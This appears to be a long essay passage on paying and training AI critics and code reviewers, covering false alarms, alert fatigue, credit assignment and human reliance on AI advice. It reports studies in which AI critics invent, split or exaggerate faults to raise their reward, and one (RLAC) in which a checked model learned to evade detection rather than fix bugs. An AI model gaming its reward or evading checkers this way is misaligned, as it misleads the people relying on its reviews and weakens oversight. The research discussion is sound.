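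A fee per catch also makes it profitable to get more catches out of the same mistakes. If the company pays $10 per catch, the 60 catches earn the vendor $600, or $1,200 if the assistant splits each one into two entries. If the fee depends on severity, the assistant can exaggerate how severe a mistake is. On the scale that the Cork pharmacists used, raising a mistake's chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.4 makes it worth four times as much. The assistant can also invent faults, which is profitable as long as nobody checks them. Experts who examined every warning could reject the invented ones, but they would find it harder to reject the split or exaggerated ones, because those point to real mistakes.

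Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable ones in another. The company could pay one vendor per catch to check code and pay another a fixed fee to give advice. The checker would have no advice to neglect, but it could still split catches and exaggerate them, and it would earn less whenever good advice left fewer mistakes to catch.

### Critics that find too much

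Researchers have seen some of this behaviour in *critics*, AI models that look for faults in work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, OpenAI's CriticGPT. Contractors put subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and recorded their changes. They then compared and rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would rate highly.

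CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 62.8% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial points much more often than people did. When reviewers edited its critiques, they invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, and contractors preferred the result to unaided human critiques 60.4% of the time.

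Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this tradeoff, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write 28 versions of each critique and chose the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. Changing the bonus moved the average number of criticised passages per critique from two to five. The researchers did not know which balance between missed bugs and false claims was best.

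CriticGPT was trained on ratings from contractors, who were told to prefer accurate, concise critiques without trivial complaints, rather than rewarded for each catch. Its rate of false claims was still high. As one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so reporting them rarely improved its rating.

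In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave such low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT found real faults that people had missed, but about three quarters of the problems it reported did not change the rating much.

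A newer study, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tied the reward more directly to the number of faults found. It trained models to compare two answers and explain which was better. Rewarding only the verdict was not enough, because leading models gave flawed criticisms in 20–30% of the cases where they chose the right answer. The study therefore also compared the model's criticisms with a person's. When it rewarded recall, the share of the person's points that the model included, the model wrote far too many criticisms and later repeated identical ones.

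Wang and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which is high only when both precision and recall are high. In the software example, F1 is 63%. If the assistant added 60 false alarms, its recall would stay at 60% but F1 would fall to 48%. Using F1 removes the gain from padding, but it requires a list of the real faults, as with planted mistakes.

### Rewarding better revisions

Researchers can avoid counting faults altogether by rewarding a critic only when the work improves. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 18,820 programming problems. They first taught the critic by example, using critiques written with the help of test results. The main training then repeated these steps:

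1. A model called the generator writes a program to solve a problem.
2. The critic reads the program and writes several alternative critiques, without seeing any test results.
3. The generator revises the program separately for each critique.
4. A computer runs each revision. The critique earns 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 if it fails any.
5. Training makes critiques that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

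If one of four critiques leads to a working program, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each critique's reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for the successful critique and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four revisions pass, or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that problem.

Splitting one fault into three no longer increases the reward, and inventing a fault can lose it, because a generator that acts on a false alarm may break a working program.

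Xie and colleagues tested the critic on difficult competition problems. The generator solved 7.88% of them at the first attempt and 11.76% after one critique. The critique turned 4.73% of all the programs from wrong to right and 0.85% from right to wrong. When the generator criticised its own work without this training, the figures were 2.30% and 1.82%, a net gain of only 0.48 percentage points. Five rounds with the trained critic raised the share solved to 16.24%. These models are old, but the comparison still shows that the reward reduced harmful advice as well as increasing useful advice.

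Some newer methods deal with harmful advice more directly. *ReCrit* (2026) gives separate rewards according to whether criticism turns a wrong answer right, turns a right one wrong, or leaves either unchanged. On a chemistry test, a model trained with a standard method fell from 56.0% to 54.5% correct after criticism, while the model trained with ReCrit rose from 50.5% to 61.0%. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic to help detect sarcasm in posts with images. It rewards feedback only when the revision is verifiably better, and treats feedback that makes no difference as neutral.

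A better revision does not prove that the critique helped. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had a model revise its answers to writing tasks under different conditions. The first drafts averaged 72.33.

| What the model received before revising | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
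| A critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
| The critique of its own answer | +2.78 |

The model improved by almost a point just by trying again, so about a third of the 2.78-point gain would probably have happened without any critique. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole gain to the critic. Trials are meant to solve this same counterfactual problem, and here the researchers could solve it easily by running the model again from the same draft.

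Kim and colleagues trained their critic with a reward that takes this into account. An AI judge reads the task, draft, critique and revision together, then scores from 1 to 10 whether the critique identified a real weakness, the model followed it, and that part of the answer improved. Critics trained this way raised the score by 2.78, versus 2.11 for critics rewarded only for a better revision and 1.90 for those rewarded only for a good critique. But writing has no tests to pass, so the reward is again an opinion about each catch. A second judge from another company chose the same best critique 89.5% of the time, which suggests the scores are fairly consistent but does not show that they are right.

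Where reliable tests exist, rewarding the finished work answers much of the economists' objection, because it removes most of the incentive to split, exaggerate or invent faults. But the reward then depends on passing the tests, and other qualities can suffer. On one set of problems, 16.6% of the programs revised with Xie and colleagues' critic ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the first drafts, although more of the revised programs were correct overall. The critic also prompted larger rewrites than self-criticism did, which might annoy a programmer who had to review them.

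The model being checked can adapt too. In one experiment in *RLAC* (2025), a critic that had stopped learning kept producing slight variations of its old tests. The model it was checking learned to avoid detection by simplifying its output instead of fixing the bugs.

Xie and colleagues' critic also earns its reward only for faults the tests can detect. A company that runs the same tests before release would have found those faults anyway, while a critic that spots a security hole the tests don't cover earns nothing. And the critic comments only after the generator has written a draft. Researchers could let it advise the generator beforehand and reward it in the same way for the finished program, so that useful early advice was rewarded too. They would still need to know how good the program would have been without the advice.

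### If catches earn nothing

People who favour scoring catches can use Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to argue against its usual conclusion. Companies already count output, such as lines of code, experiments and completed tasks. If they reward output and give no credit for catches, effort will shift from prevention, which goes unmeasured, to the measured work, as it did in the factories Repenning and Sterman studied. A fixed wage protects unmeasured work only if no other work earns a bonus, and few companies are likely to stop rewarding output.

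Opponents of scoring can answer that recognition doesn't require a count. Weick wanted organisations to praise reliability. A company could also keep a log for staff to learn from without using the totals to judge anyone, much as NASA collects pilots' reports without paying for them. This takes some discipline because totals are tempting to use, as NASA did with its record number of reports.

A company that pays for catches can at least make inventing them unprofitable. Suppose it pays $10 per warning, has an expert examine one warning in ten at random, and charges the vendor a penalty for each false alarm found. An invented warning earns $10 nine times out of ten, so on average it loses money if the penalty is more than $90. The vendor would also be penalized for honest errors, and might keep quiet about a real bug it was unsure of. The vendor would still have no reason to give the early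 advice that stops a programmer from making the mistake.

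## Do false alarms use up the gain?

A programmer who reads a false alarm loses time and may change code that was right. A log of catches doesn't include these losses, and neither did the tests with mistakes planted in research papers. A trial includes them if the researchers measure hours as well as mistakes. Opponents of scoring expect the losses to grow wherever catches earn a reward. To weigh the losses against the gain, researchers need a common unit, such as hours of work.

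### The value of one warning

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent. They also give a rule for deciding which comments the reviewer should make. The value of a comment is

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is the cost saved if it is right, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. Someone pays *V* for every comment, because nobody knows in advance which ones are right. *F* covers any further loss from a wrong comment, such as a needless change to working code or, in research, a good experiment that nobody runs.

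A comment is worth making if its value is above zero. Multiplying out the last term gives *pS* − *V* − *F* + *pF* > 0, which means that *p*(*S* + *F*) must be greater than *V* + *F*. The threshold is therefore

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose a warning takes half an hour to check and a false alarm wastes another hour. If the mistake would waste ten hours, the assistant should speak up when its chance of being right is above 1.5/11, or about 14%, so it should do so even when it is probably wrong. If the mistake would waste one hour, the threshold is 1.5/2, or 75%. If the mistake would waste less than the half hour it takes to check the warning, the threshold is above 100%, and the assistant should not mention the mistake even when it is certain. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

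In the software example, checking the 90 warnings takes 45 hours, and the 30 false alarms waste another 30 hours. The table shows the hours saved minus these 75, assuming each item counted saves ten hours.

| What counts as a saving | Number | Hours saved | Net value in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | 60 | 600 | 525 |
| Corrections | 50 | 500 | 425 |
| Prevented mistakes | 15 | 150 | 75 |
| Prevented harms | 3 | 30 | −45 |

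If ten hours is the average time lost to a mistake that gets past every check, the third row is the right one, because removing a mistake that a later check would have found saves little. The false alarms then take up 45 hours, including the time to check them, which is 30% of the 150 hours saved. The last row is negative because it assumes that a failure wastes only ten hours, and the warnings break even at 25. If a failure costs $10,000, as assumed earlier, and an hour of a programmer's time costs $100, each failure is equivalent to 100 hours and the warnings save a net 225 hours.

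The total can be positive even if many of the warnings were not worth giving. Only 15 of the 60 catches prevented a mistake, so the average catch saved 2.5 hours, and a typical warning is worth giving if its chance of being right is above 1.5/3.5, or 43%. The assistant's precision was 67%, well above that threshold. But suppose it was right in 45 of the 50 warnings it was surest of, and in only 15 of the other 40. The first 50 would then save a net 82.5 hours, and the other 40 would lose 7.5. The company would do better without those 40, although recall would fall from 60% to 45%.

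### OpenAI's reviewer in use

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in Codex's code reviewer in return for higher precision, because people tend to bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. Developers can shift the balance by instructing the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical faults, or as many as it can find. OpenAI also found that the reviewer caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines.

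By late 2025 the reviewer was checking every proposed change at OpenAI and more than 100,000 changes a day elsewhere. People at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% when Codex had written all of the code and 53% when people had written it. The reviewer may be wrong more often about Codex's code, or people may care less about code they did not write. Trębacz and colleagues think the reviewer is similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this.

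They also report that fewer changes now need a bug fix after release. This is closer to evidence of prevented mistakes than the 52.7% is, but they give no figures and had no comparison group.

Checking a comment can take longer than half an hour. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) described comments from Codex that seemed wrong at first but proved right after an hour's investigation. A programmer without an hour to spare would probably have counted them as false alarms. If every comment took an hour to check, the threshold for the average catch would rise from 43% to 57%.

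A checker that grades a model's work during training should warn much more freely. Nobody has to read its warnings, so *V* is close to zero, and a false alarm only means that one correct program among many gets too little reward. A missed bug does more damage, because training then rewards the model for writing it and makes similar bugs more likely. If *V* is zero, a false alarm does as much harm as six minutes of lost time, and a missed bug as much as ten hours, the threshold is about 1%. The bugs that CriticGPT invented would matter less here than in reviews sent to programmers, but they would still matter somewhat, since a model trained with an oversensitive checker may learn to write overcautious code. OpenAI therefore treats training a reviewer for people as a separate task.

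### What an acceptance rate leaves out

OpenAI's 52.7% is the share of the reviewer's warnings after which authors changed their code, so it can differ from the reviewer's precision. A reviewer that is right 90% of the time would get the same rate if authors ignored about two in five of the real mistakes it flagged. A reviewer that is right only 40% of the time would also get that rate if authors fixed every real mistake it flagged and changed sound code after a fifth of its false alarms.

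The rate also depends on what counts as acceptance. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 AI comments on open-source Python projects and counts the discussions that someone marked as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers AI comments that proposed specific code and counts a suggestion as adopted only if the final code moved closer to it.

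| Study | What counted as acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code | Codex 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The final code moved closer to the suggestion | AI reviewers 16.6%, human reviewers 56.5% |

The two figures for Codex are close, which gives OpenAI's number some independent support. Copilot's higher rate does not show that it is the better reviewer, because the tools' resolved comments were about different things. About 88% of those from Codex and Cursor were about code that did not work properly, compared with 18% of those from Copilot. Many of Copilot's were about documentation or other ways to write the code. People also accepted comments with a ready-to-apply fix more often than comments without one (75.5% against 64.6%).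 A vendor could therefore raise its acceptance rate by having its reviewer suggest more small fixes, such as spelling corrections.

A change to the code does not always remove the mistake. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. The programmer may only reformat the line, or block negative numbers but still let zero through. A complete repair can also fail later, when someone edits another part of the program that the repair relies on.

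Alenezi wrote artificial histories of this kind for 441 review comments on small programs and ran tests after each revision. In 631 cases the fault was still present, and a rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed was wrong in 460 of them. Counting changed lines can therefore badly overstate the number of corrections. Alenezi chose how often each kind of history occurred, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common false repairs are in real projects.

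Not every ignored comment is a false alarm, either. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 AI suggestions that nobody had adopted but someone had answered. Only 28.7% were incorrect, and in another 24.0% the programmer had fixed the problem in a different way. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that were still marked unresolved. In 24% the programmer had accepted the advice, and in 14% the comment was wrong. But only about 7% of the unresolved comments in their data had received any reply, so we can't tell from these samples what share of all ignored comments were false alarms.

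*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on programs that were supposed to be correct. The reviewers rejected 10.6% of them when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain the fault and propose a fix. Many of the rejected programs turned out to have real defects, so even researchers who set out to count false alarms can mislabel them. Still, a false-alarm rate near 10% would waste a lot of time in ordinary work, where most code is sound. In the software example, wrongly rejecting 10.6% of the 900 clean changes would produce about 95 false alarms instead of 30. With the same 60 catches, the warnings would take about 173 hours to handle and save 150, so false alarms would use up the whole gain.

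Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, argue that noisy comments already do damage. Projects merged 45% of the code changes by AI agents that only AI had reviewed, and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The researchers searched the AI comments on 98 abandoned changes for words that indicate a serious or important problem. On 60% of these changes, at most 30% of the comments contained such words. But the researchers did not run the same search on the merged changes, where the comments may have been just as noisy. The gap in merge rates may also exist partly because people declined to review changes that looked unpromising.

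### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have much longer experience with ignored warnings, because prescribing software has alerted doctors to allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses for decades. Doctors can usually override an alert and continue with the order. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Across the studies, experts judged 29% to 100% of the overrides they checked to be appropriate. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

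Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The software's warning may have been correct, but a doctor who knows that two drugs interact and has a plan for it has not made a mistake.

The acceptance rate is a poor measure of precision here too. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, of which doctors accepted 40%. Experts reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 68% appropriate. If 68% of all the overrides were appropriate, and every accepted alert was correct, then doctors wrongly overrode 19% of the alerts, and precision was about 59%. This estimate is rough because the sample came from the doctors who overrode the most alerts.

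Even when doctors are usually right to override alerts, the few wrong overrides can do most of the harm. In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues included, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Harvard RMF reports that about four in five of the overrides in such a study were appropriate. At that rate, the 20 inappropriate overrides in every 100 would account for about 3.3 events, and the 80 appropriate ones for about 2.2.

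### When people stop listening

OpenAI's formula treats *F* as a fixed loss, but a false alarm can also make people less likely to act on the next catch. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. They had received about 1.3 million reminders, for instance to give a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

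Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But acceptance of six new reminders did not steadily decline over time. This suggests that the problem was the number of reminders and their repetition, rather than their age. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so even the correct ones can have prevented very little.

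This study compared clinicians who happened to receive different numbers of reminders, and they may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which overload alone would not explain. The evidence from software is weaker still. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), many programmers wrote that a heavy load of reviews makes people skim, but the paper collects opinions and does not test the claim.

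If programmers did react like the clinicians, false alarms would lose far more time than they waste directly. Suppose the assistant in the software example gives 30 more false alarms, and programmers become 30% less likely to act on a catch. Corrections fall from 50 to 35, and the hours saved fall from 150 to 105. The extra false alarms waste 45 hours directly and lose another 45 because programmers ignore more catches. Each extra one loses three hours instead of 1.5, and the net value of all the warnings falls from 75 hours to −15. Including this loss in *F* raises the threshold for a ten-hour mistake from 14% to 24%.

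A false alarm can do even more harm as trust falls, because a programmer who is already annoyed may turn the assistant off after one more and lose every later catch. After that, neither false alarms nor catches have any effect. One participant in the hospital study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because staff had stopped relying on the alerts.

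For this reason, a company cannot value each warning separately and add up the results. A comment about naming may be worth making on its own but do more harm than good if it comes with ten others and the programmer skips the one about a security hole. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, fatigue from one type of alert may also make doctors less responsive to other types.

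High precision also carries a risk, because people may trust the assistant too much. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. The formula covers only the comments the assistant makes, so it leaves out any harm that results when people stop checking because it made none.

Some false alarms can be avoided without catching fewer mistakes. For example, a hospital can stop repeating an alert once a doctor has considered it for that patient. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 32% said AI feedback can be wrong because the tool lacks unwritten knowledge about the project, and 55% used instructions written for their own team or codebase to make the feedback more precise.

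### What a workplace would have to measure

A company that wants to know whether its own assistant is worth the interruptions can estimate each term in the formula. For *p*, experts would examine a random sample of warnings without knowing how the authors responded. The sample must include warnings that authors ignored, and the experts need enough time to investigate each one. For *V*, the company would time how long people take to decide, and for *F*, it would record the work that false alarms caused, including repairs to correct code that someone had changed. *S* depends on how much similar mistakes have cost and how many of those mistakes later checks would have caught.

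These measurements still leave out trust, which the company could study by randomly assigning teams to different settings. Half the teams would see all 90 warnings per 1,000 changes, and the other half would see only the 50 the assistant is surest of. The company would compare how often the two groups act on the catches that appear under both settings. If the rate is 83% with few warnings and 58% with many, about 50 catches in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 45 shared catches per 1,000 changes, each group would need a little more than 1,000 changes. Both numbers would be higher if members of a team respond alike.

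With a difference that large, the extra 40 warnings would do more harm than good. Teams that saw every warning would get 60 catches per 1,000 changes but act on only 35. If later checks would still have removed 70% of those mistakes, acting on the warnings would prevent about 10.5. The other teams would get 45 catches, act on about 37, and prevent about 11.

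## Would the mistake have been caught anyway?

In the software example, later checks would have removed 35 of the 50 mistakes that programmers corrected after a warning, so only 15 count as prevented. But the assistant found all 50, and its vendor might reasonably ask why the other 35 don't count. Philosophers disagree about cases like this even when they stipulate exactly what the backup would have done. A company's backup checks may also change once it starts using the assistant, because people who expect the assistant to find the mistakes may look less carefully themselves.

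### A catch with a wall behind it

A fielder catches a cricket ball that is heading for a window. A thick wall between the fielder and the window would have stopped the ball anyway. Did the catch prevent the window from breaking?

The philosopher Michael McDermott raised this case in 1995. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) reports that McDermott found most people at first say the fielder didn't protect the window, but that an argument can change their minds. If neither the fielder nor the wall had been there, the ball would have hit the window, so between them they protected it. The ball never reached the wall, so the wall did nothing, and it must have been the fielder who protected the window.

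John Collins showed in *Preemptive Prevention* (2000) that the answer depends on the backup. People are more inclined to say that the first fielder saved the window if a second fielder stands behind him than if a wall does. They are even less inclined to say so if the window is on the moon, where gravity would have kept the ball from reaching it. Collins argues that this is because we ignore possibilities that seem too far-fetched. A second fielder could easily drop the ball, but a ball is unlikely to get past a thick wall and will certainly not reach the moon.

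The philosopher David Lewis defended both answers in *Causation as Influence* (2004). We can say that the fielder saved the window if we take seriously the possibility that the ball would have flown over the wall or broken through it. If we set those possibilities aside, we can say that the window was never in danger. Lewis thought a good theory should explain why we hesitate between the two answers, rather than declare one correct.

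Asking only whether the window would have broken without the catch can give the wrong answer. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, shows why with a poisoning. An assassin poisons someone's coffee, and the victim drinks it and dies. If the assassin had not done it, a backup assassin would have. Let *A* be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee and 0 if not, and let *B* be the same for the backup. Then *B* = 1 − *A*, and the victim dies if either *A* or *B* is 1. Changing *A* from 1 to 0 changes *B* from 0 to 1, so the victim dies either way. By this test, the assassin did not cause the death, but nearly everyone would say that the assassin did.

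In software, a colleague who reviews the code is like the second fielder, while an automatic test that always fails when a certain bug is present is more like the wall. Suppose colleagues would have removed 15 of the 35 mistakes and automatic tests the other 20. The assistant then gets credit for 50 corrections if we count them all, 30 if we exclude mistakes the tests would have removed, and 15 if we also exclude those colleagues would have removed.

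Hitchcock concludes from such cases that there are several causal relations and no further fact about which of them is the real one. A company therefore has to decide what it wants to know before it picks a number. If it wants to know how many bugs the assistant kept out of the finished software, it can use a probability instead of judging what is far-fetched. If a colleague would have missed a particular bug one time in five, the assistant's catch prevented 0.2 of a mistake on average. If an automatic test would have missed it one time in 10,000, the catch prevented almost nothing, although it may have saved the programmer some time.

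### Two ways to divide the credit

Suppose a document contains ten mistakes. The assistant catches six and a colleague catches five. They catch four of the same mistakes, so together they catch seven.

A checker's *removal credit* is the number of caught mistakes that would have been missed without that checker. Without the assistant, the colleague would still catch five, so the assistant gets credit for two. Without the colleague, the assistant would still catch six, so the colleague gets credit for one. Neither gets credit for the four mistakes they both caught.

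The *Shapley value*, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, divides credit for all seven catches among the checkers. Each checker's share is the number of new catches it contributes when the checkers are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| | Assistant | Colleague | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New catches if the assistant goes first | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| New catches if the colleague goes first | 2 | 5 | 7 |
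| Shapley value (average of the two) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Removal credit | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In this kind of problem, the Shapley value splits the credit for each catch equally among everyone who made it. The table also shows why an ordinary log is misleading. If the assistant always checks first and its catches are corrected before the colleague sees the document, the log will show six catches for the assistant and one for the colleague. If the order were reversed, the log would show five for the colleague and two for the assistant, even though neither had become better or worse at finding mistakes.

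Removal credit is the right number for deciding whether to keep a checker. Suppose each mistake costs the company $1,000 and the assistant costs $3,000 per document. Dropping the assistant saves $3,000 and lets through two more mistakes, which cost $2,000, so the company should drop it. A manager who used the Shapley value would think the assistant was worth $4,000 and keep it.

But the company has to recalculate removal credits after each decision. If two checkers catch exactly the same seven mistakes, each has a removal credit of zero, but a manager who dismissed both at once would let all seven through. Extra runs of the same AI model can have this problem too. Litvak could have dropped any one of the three runs of one model and still caught the same mistakes.

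The Shapley value is better suited to sharing a reward. If the company has a $700 bonus for the seven catches, removal credit pays out only $300. The Shapley value gives $400 to the assistant's vendor and $300 to the colleague. It pays out the whole bonus and gives equally useful checkers equal shares, though it is not the only way to divide the money.

When a correction needs several participants, their removal credits add up to more than one correction. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person and several AI agents running experiments together. Between 59% and 68% of their corrections involved two or more participants in making, noticing or fixing the error. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had shifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and two of the agents then identified and corrected the bias behind the shift.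 If the correction needed all three, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so each gets a removal credit of one, for a total of three. The Shapley value instead gives each a third of the credit for the correction.

The agent that led this team introduced more errors than any other participant and caught many of its own. Neither rule should reward those catches in full, because they only undo damage the agent had done.

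### Removal credit as a training reward

Researchers also use removal credit to train teams of AI agents. If every agent receives the team's total score as its reward, an agent cannot easily learn which of its own actions helped, because the score depends on what all the others did. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed *difference rewards* to deal with this. An agent's reward is

*D* = *G* − *G*₀

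where *G* is the team's score and *G*₀ is the score the team would have had without that agent. In the example, the assistant's reward is 7 − 5 = 2. Since the agent's own actions do not affect *G*₀, anything it does to increase *D* increases the team's score by the same amount.

The difference reward encourages a critic to look for mistakes that other critics miss. Suppose a critic has time to find either one mistake that all the others miss or three that one other critic always catches. Its difference reward is one for the new mistake and zero for the three duplicates. With the Shapley value, its reward would be one for the new mistake and 1.5 for the duplicates, so training would favour the duplicates, which add nothing to the team's score.

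Duplicate findings still have value if the colleague is unreliable. If the colleague misses each of the three mistakes half the time, finding all three earns an average difference reward of 1.5, so the critic should check for them. This calculation works only if the researchers know how the colleague would have performed without the critic. If the colleague is another AI model, they can find out by running the team again without the critic, but this is much harder if the colleague is a person who has worked alongside the assistant for a year.

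### People who check with AI help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI help changes what people catch. Sampura Research led the study, with researchers from Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions. The team collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the panel's answer.

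Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. For another group, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Share of questions the panels answered correctly | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
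| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All questions, help from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions, help from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |

For every 1,000 questions, Sonnet alone got 347 wrong. Panels without help answered about 127 of those correctly, but panels with Sonnet's help answered only about 71. Most of this loss doesn't show in the overall results because the panels with help did better on questions Sonnet had got right. That improvement is little use to a company that employs people to catch Sonnet's mistakes, because it already has the right answers to those questions.

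People chose poorly among Sonnet's suggestions. In the test of spotting lies, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time, while picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The wrong answer was probably tempting in itself, and Sonnet's reasons may have made it more so.

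This evidence is limited because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also counted a question as one the model "got wrong" if the model failed it when tested alone, but the advice people saw sometimes differed from that answer. Before cleaning, the data for one set of questions had about seven answers instead of three in each panel without help, which made people without help look more accurate than they were. A company that compares two review processes could make the same mistake if one has more reviewers.

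The study also gives a reason to keep people as backups. A panel's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with Gemini's (0.60), so a person working alone is more likely than a second model to catch what the first model missed. But it is hard to know when to take the person's answer. Someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet and the unassisted panel would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, whereas the automatic methods that Shi and colleagues tried did slightly worse on average than using the better of the two alone.

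### When the assistant is wrong on purpose

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that gave 359 people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

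A third of the participants worked alone, and the rest could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the problems it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% of those it was set to answer incorrectly.

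People asked the chatbot about slightly more than half of the problems. When they asked and it was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised their confidence in their answers by 11.7 percentage points, although about half of its answers were wrong. The researchers decided what the chatbot would answer, so it matters little here that GPT-4o is an old model.

At these rates, the chatbot would help people on average if it were right about more than 36% of the problems. Most current assistants would easily manage that on such problems, so using one is usually sensible. On the problems the chatbot got wrong, people would have solved 45.8% without it, and with it they lost almost a third of those correct answers. In two further experiments, neither time pressure nor a combination of payment for correct answers and immediate feedback removed the effect.

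These results are about wrong advice, so they don't show how often people take an assistant's silence as approval, which Trębacz and colleagues worried about in code review.

Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond reasoning puzzles. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes without any visible failure. They often missed these mistakes but felt highly confident.

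Laziness may be only part of the reason people with an assistant miss mistakes. Many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did check the work, but their checks were too general to expose the defect, or they saw evidence of it and misread it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a study of nurses in which the researchers also rejected lack of effort as the cause. They think poor AI predictions changed how the nurses thought about their patients. If so, telling people to try harder will not restore the backup check.

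### How much work people hand over

A company that is worried about this could measure how much of the work its staff now leave to the assistant. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a way to do it. Software records a person's screen, keystrokes and clicks and divides the session into steps. For each step in which the person used AI, a language model lists the steps that an average person would have needed to reach the same point without it. If the real session has *n* steps and the imagined one has *m*, then

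offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

A session that took 12 steps but would have taken 20 without AI scores 8/20, or 0.4. A score of 0 means the AI saved no steps.

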